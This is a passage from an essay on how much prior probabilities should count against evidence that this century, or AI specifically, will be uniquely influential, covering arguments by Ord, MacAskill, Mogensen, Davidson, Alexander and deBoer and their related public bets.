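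Ord objects to spreading the probability of being pivotal evenly across the centuries up to some arbitrary end date. Some events that would make a century pivotal can happen only once. If humanity dies out, or some group permanently fixes its values in place, no later century can be pivotal for that reason. Earlier centuries are therefore more likely to be pivotal, and the prior should decline with time.

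To show how much this matters, he uses Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period, and that we treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If *n* periods have passed without the event, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about one in 2,000. The Jeffreys prior, a different starting assumption that Ord prefers, halves it to one in 4,000.

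He then measures time by the number of lifetimes that have ended instead of in seconds. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the coming century amounts to about a twentieth of history so far, and the chance is about one in 20, or one in 40 with the Jeffreys prior. Ord remarks that Gott's method yields the same kind of prior. That explains why one in 20 is so close to the 8% for the end of humanity, since the two calculations are nearly the same and differ only slightly in their counts of the living and the dead.

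MacAskill was not persuaded. He thought it extraordinary that almost everything about the fate of the universe should be decided now, with hardly anyone noticing, and felt that a prior that made this seem ordinary was a trick. Under Laplace's rule, the first human should be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if billions were to follow. The rule's answer also depends on whether we start counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution. And the rule assigns the same chance to a permanent victory for Kantian values, for fascist values and for any other values we can name, so by adding up enough of them we could make some victory this century nearly certain.

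One of his objections involves a world with only three people. The rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1, because one of the three must be the most influential.

The missing quarter, which is the chance that a pivotal event never happens to any of the three, shows what the two men disagree about. Such a chance makes sense for an extinction or a permanent victory for one set of values, but not for a superlative, because somebody has to rank first. Another commenter compared the first year in which anyone is named Steve with the year that has the most Steves. We should expect the first Steve to appear early, but we have no such reason to expect the year with the most Steves to be early.

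Ord largely agreed about superlatives. He said he wouldn't use Laplace's rule for them when the total population is known, only when it is radically uncertain or when an early event rules out later ones. To handle the problem of multiplying hypotheses, he would first judge how long each event should take to reach a 50% chance, then use the rule only to update that judgement as centuries pass without the event. His answer about the start date was weaker, although MacAskill's prior needs an equally arbitrary end date. He also argued that MacAskill's prior proves too much. If extinction this century would make this century or the next a strong candidate for the most influential, then a tiny prior on being the most influential century implies a tiny chance of extinction, and we can't learn that we are safe merely by assuming a long future.

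### Mogensen's criticism

Mogensen (2022) makes a similar complaint in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. MacAskill's published version of the hypothesis includes the assumption that an astronomical number of people will follow us. Parfit and others who believe we live at the hinge of history think our time matters precisely because there may be no one after us. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive, and preventing extinction would not be urgent.

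Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is the last century and a 90% chance that a million centuries remain, counting ours. The self-sampling assumption requires us to work out the chance that ours is the most influential century left in each case, and then take the average, weighted by probability. If this is the last century, it is certainly the most influential one left, so the average is just over 10%. Dividing one by the expected number of centuries would instead give about one in 900,000. In symbols, the prior is E(1/*N*) and not 1/E(*N*), where *N* is the number of centuries left. With a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, Mogensen finds a prior at least thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

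The correction is sound, but almost all of the 10% comes from the case where our century is the hinge because there is no vast future to compete with it. The chance that we are at the hinge *and* have a vast future ahead is still tiny, and MacAskill had said in a 2020 edit to his post that he meant this combined claim. Mogensen argues that believers in the hinge weren't claiming both.

MacAskill also makes an argument that doesn't depend on priors. Influence has grown through history as people have learned more, so we should expect our descendants to be more influential than we are. For example, a well-educated European in 1600 would have done better to pass his money on to us than to try to improve the distant future himself. Mogensen replies that this makes us more influential than everyone before us, which the self-sampling assumption also tells us to doubt. The argument also relies on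 a distinction between spending and investing that MacAskill never draws clearly. Persuading people to become altruists counts as investing, for instance, while changing their values in other lasting ways seems to count as spending.

### The most influential time, or merely a large event

MacAskill's one in 100,000 and Alexander's 30% could both be correct, because only MacAskill compares our time with everything still to come. Suppose revolutions keep arriving at Alexander's rate of 0.3 per lifetime, and a lifetime is a century. Over 100,000 centuries there would be 30,000 revolutions. We would have roughly a 30% chance of seeing one, and a one in 100,000 chance of living in the century with the greatest one.

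Growth may run into limits long before the 30,000th revolution. The largest changes would then cluster early in history, which would make our century a better candidate for the greatest. MacAskill accepts that we are unusually early, still on one planet and growing unusually fast. He says in his 2019 post that such facts should raise our estimate substantially, though not to anything like 10%.

The two questions overlap if AI permanently settles who or what controls the future, since that would be both a large event and, almost by definition, the most influential moment in history. A person can't give it a 10% chance of happening this century, expect civilisation to last a million centuries, and still hold that the chance of living at the most influential time is one in 100,000. MacAskill concludes from this conflict that we should doubt the story about AI, while Ord concludes that something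 must be wrong with the prior.

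## How much should the prior count against evidence about AI?

Alexander calls prior probabilities "easy-come, easy-go". His example is a baby with a 0.05% prior chance of being born in Los Angeles. If she looks out of the maternity ward window and sees the Hollywood sign, she should immediately become nearly certain that she is in Los Angeles.

The sign is good evidence because hardly anyone born elsewhere sees it. Under Bayes' rule, you multiply the prior odds of a claim by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The baby starts with odds of 1 to 1,999, so she needs a Bayes factor of about 200,000 to be 99% sure. A famous landmark can provide that, but most evidence is much weaker.

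Suppose the evidence about AI has a Bayes factor of 100. Alexander's prior of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, which this evidence raises to 300 to 7, or 98%. The same factor raises the smaller priors much less.

| Claim | Prior | After a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A revolution on the scale of agriculture or industry happens in your lifetime (Alexander) | 30% | 98% |
| The most important period in human history falls in your lifetime (deBoer, corrected) | 0.033% | 3% |
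| This is the most influential century ever (MacAskill) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

Evidence does not always overcome a prior easily. Someone who starts from deBoer's figure needs evidence about 1,300 times stronger than Alexander does to end up equally confident.

The three priors are for different claims, though, and the same evidence would rarely have the same Bayes factor for all of them. Alexander's rate implies 30,000 revolutions over 100,000 centuries. If we became certain that AI would bring one of them this century, the chance that this century contains the greatest one would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 30,000. Even overwhelming evidence that AI will bring a revolution is therefore weak evidence that it will bring the greatest one ever, unless we also have reason to think that AI will settle the future for good.

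### Many centuries have seemed decisive

The best argument for deBoer's caution comes from MacAskill. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he asks how often people would have had strong-seeming evidence that they lived at the hinge of history when they did not. His candidates include the times of Moses, Buddha, Christ and Mohammed, the Reformation, the colonial period, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars.

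He conservatively assumes that just one century in the past 10,000 years looked decisive in this way. An ordinary century then has a 1% chance of producing such evidence. Even if the truly decisive century were certain to produce it, the Bayes factor would be only 100, which would raise his prior from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. If ten of those hundred centuries looked decisive, which his list makes plausible, the factor would be 10.

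MacAskill compares living at the most influential time ever to dealing a deck of cards in perfect order. Every order is equally unlikely from a shuffled deck, but perfect order has another obvious explanation, that nobody shuffled. If you seem to be living at the most influential time ever, the other explanation is that you are reasoning badly. People notice the present more than the past or future, and they have overestimated the dangers of earlier technologies, including trains and bicycles. MacAskill doesn't like to dismiss an argument just because its supporters may be biased, and he recommends an essay by Alexander on why not. But he thinks the risk of bias should make us cautious about moving far from the prior.

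If there is a 1% chance that we would have talked ourselves into a claim even though it was false, then no argument for it can have a Bayes factor above 100, however convincing it sounds. A person who starts at one in 3,000 can listen to every argument for an AI revolution and, without inconsistency, stop at about 3%. DeBoer had said only that people overrate their own era, while MacAskill's version shows how much that should matter.

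The prior matters less for Alexander's claim, because a Bayes factor of 10 still raises a probability of 30% to 81%. What counts as a false alarm also depends on the claim. People who thought the early Industrial Revolution was the most influential time in history were probably wrong, in MacAskill's view, but people who thought a change as large as farming had begun were right. The religious upheavals on his list were not economic revolutions, so they are weak evidence of how often people wrongly expect one.

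### Davidson's prior for AI alone

Alexander's 30% covers revolutions of every kind. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated a prior for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year how much labour and computing power has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asked what probability she should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

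Davidson treated each year as a trial that could have produced AGI. Laplace's rule of succession would give the first trial a 50% chance of success, which Davidson thought was far too high. It would also lead to a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He preferred a first-trial probability of about 1/300, based on how often ambitious technologies succeed. This implies a 50% chance of success within the first 300 years.

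By the end of 2020, there had been 64 failures. The chance of another failure was 363/364 in 2021, 364/365 in 2022, and so on up to 378/379 in 2036. When we multiply these sixteen fractions, nearly everything cancels, leaving (299 + 64)/(299 + 80), or 363/379. This gives about a 96% chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 and a 4% chance of AGI.

Like deBoer and Alexander, Davidson had to choose what to count. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using researcher-years and 15% using computing power. The last two were higher because he counted percentage increases in labour and computing, much as Alexander counts percentage increases in GDP, and he expected both to grow quickly, giving many trials before 2036. He combined the three measures, gave 10% initial weight to the possibility that AGI can never be built, and arrived at 8%. Other inputs he found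 plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

The choice of measure changes Davidson's answer by a factor of about four, while Alexander's prior is about 900 times deBoer's. Davidson's measures disagree less because they all start in 1956 rather than with the first humans. His answer depends more on the first-trial probability, which he set largely by judgement. With calendar years as the measure, raising that probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100 increased the answer from 1% to 9%.

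Davidson also found that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away. To get a figure much below 5% for 2036, you would have to believe that someone in 1956 should have expected AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson's prior deliberately leaves out nearly everything people have learned about what AI can do. If we update the calendar version by counting 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, the chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. The estimate has gone down even though AI reached expert level in many fields over those years, because the person in isolation knows only that another six years have passed without AGI. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for people who would then look at the evidence.

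### Which evidence escapes the objection?

MacAskill's objection works best against evidence that people could find in any century, such as a feeling that the times are momentous or an eloquent prophet. It works less well against measurements, because they can also show that a period is ordinary.

Alexander uses both kinds of evidence in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 Astral Codex Ten post listing his forecasts. He relies partly on a graph from METR, which estimates the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take humans. That length has grown exponentially, and the graph would show it if progress had stalled. Nobody in the Reformation had anything comparable. But he also writes that harder-to-measure qualities, such as situational awareness, feel to him as if they are improving about as fast. MacAskill's objection applies much more to that impression than to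 the graph.

Resolved forecasts are also harder to distort. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at traditional questions, such as which party will win an election. The scores depend on what happens, so enthusiasm about AI can't raise them. He says researchers still need to find out how well AI handles other kinds of questions, including what would happen *if* a party won.

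Forecasts about AI itself can be harder to interpret. One reader of Astral Codex Ten reviewed how the *AI 2027* team had graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that the good ones were trivial. He said everyone in 2024 knew that AI agents were becoming more useful for coding. Another reader disagreed, saying that no agents were even sometimes useful until spring 2025. They were arguing about a Bayes factor, since a correct forecast supports a theory only to the extent that people who reject the theory would have expected something else.

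TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) describes a failed forecast that deBoer cites: in 1998, a distinguished geneticist told deBoer's class at school that genome research would leave no work for doctors within a decade. DeBoer also argues that US productivity and GDP are growing at almost the same rate as in the mid-1990s, despite the internet and the smartphone. Productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade, but he is cautious about reading much into one year.

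These economic figures are measurements too, so they should be weighed as seriously as METR's graph. How much they count against a revolution depends on how soon one should show up in the data. Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years after becoming invaluable to reach most jobs. Ordinary productivity growth in the mid-2020s is about as likely on his view as on deBoer's, so its Bayes factor is close to 1, and Alexander can't yet use the economy as evidence for his side either.

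Even excellent measurements of AI's abilities can't establish that a revolution is coming, because those abilities would also have to transform the economy. Part of the argument that they will is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Alexander calls the speed of this process one of the biggest blank spots in his model. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that we should think of AI as a normal technology unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Alexander and Narayanan disagree about what to expect, but both think self-improvement could change the forecast.

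### How much evidence does Alexander need?

Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war or international pause on AI research. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is a less demanding definition than Davidson's.

If we treat AGI in his sense as the start of a revolution, he needs a Bayes factor of only 7 to get from his 30% prior to 75%. The factor should be somewhat larger, because the 30% also covers revolutions unrelated to AI. He would need a factor of 9,000 to reach 75% from deBoer's 0.033%. Davidson's 8% is a more natural prior for AI, and getting from there to 50% takes a factor of about 12.

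Several moderately strong pieces of evidence could easily combine to give a Bayes factor of 12. They could reach 9,000 if they were independent, because their Bayes factors would then multiply. But most AI benchmarks rise together because the same models improve on all of them, so ten graphs of that progress are worth much less than ten separate reasons. A reader who accepts Alexander's prior can find his forecast reasonable on fairly modest evidence, while one who accepts deBoer's would need evidence closer in strength to the Hollywood sign.

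Alexander leaves some room for deBoer's kind of caution. He puts 25% of his probability after 2045, partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly because of what he calls a naive overapplication of the rule that nothing ever happens.

### DeBoer's wager

In February 2026, deBoer offered Alexander a $5,000 bet with 17 conditions. DeBoer loses unless all of them hold on 14 February 2029. Manifold's prediction market page *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists the conditions in full.

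Most of the limits are very wide. Inflation-adjusted US GDP can fall by 30% or rise by 35%. The S&P 500 share index can lose 60% of its value or more than triple. Productivity can grow by up to 8% in any year and up to 20% over the three years, and no occupational category can lose half its jobs.

According to TBPN Digest's account, which is based on an interview with deBoer, Alexander balked at three years and proposed ten. DeBoer saw this as a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a more modest one when challenged. He argued that 18% unemployment isn't an extravagant figure for people who really believe in mass job losses.

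That complaint is fair against anyone who predicts mass unemployment by 2029, but it doesn't fit the forecasts Alexander published in June. In the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and takes over more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. Someone with those views should expect to lose a three-year bet and might well lose a ten-year one. Alexander also says he always had longer timelines than most of the *AI 2027* team and thought there was only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as in their scenario. Still, he put his name to that scenario, so deBoer had some reason to hold him to it.

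In February 2026, traders on Manifold gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning. Kling also put it at about 60%, but he rejects deBoer's scepticism and expects many or all of the limits to be breached within six to eight years.

In April, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal" in each of the following* listed odds for each condition. Most were between 85% and 92%, but productivity was at 78% and the job categories at 71%. If the 17 conditions were independent, deBoer would have only an 8% chance of winning. The traders' much higher figure for the whole set makes sense if the conditions tend to hold or fail together, as they would in a general economic upheaval.

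DeBoer could also lose the bet for reasons that have little to do with AI. Kling points out that a tiny subcategory could shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000, and it's unclear from the wording whether that would count. In a comment under Kling's post, deBoer said it was hard to find thresholds that a catastrophe unrelated to AI wouldn't cross, since unemployment had reached 15% only five years earlier.

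The bet mainly tests how quickly AI affects the economy, and is a poor test of the two priors. Alexander's 0.3 revolutions, spread evenly over an 80-year life, come to about a 1% chance in any three years. Going by his prior alone, even Alexander should expect no revolution before 2029, so a win for deBoer would be almost no evidence about which prior was better. A loss caused by AI would be much stronger evidence, because deBoer's even spread over 300,000 years gives any three of them only a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the most important event.

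### MacAskill's bet on growth

MacAskill made his own bet in August 2026, with a longer deadline and a single measure. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) states that his side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year, by the end of 2033. That is about seven years of growth at 2% a year. MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. Three other people joined at the same odds, bringing the total stakes to $60,000 on explosive growth and $240,000 against it.

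The terms avoid some of the problems with deBoer's wager. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and a crash can't win the bet for MacAskill's side. The terms also specify that only humans count as people, in case official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

At odds of 4:1, a bettor on explosive growth breaks even if its probability is 20%. MacAskill's willingness to bet suggests he puts the chance at least that high, though people also bet to make a point. This is compatible with his prior of 1 in 100,000 that this is the most influential century ever. A year of 15% growth could happen without making this century the most influential, and it wouldn't be enough for a singularity in Hanson's sense either. If incomes kept growing at that rate, they would double about every five years, whereas each of Hanson's earlier revolutions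 made the economy grow over a hundred times faster.
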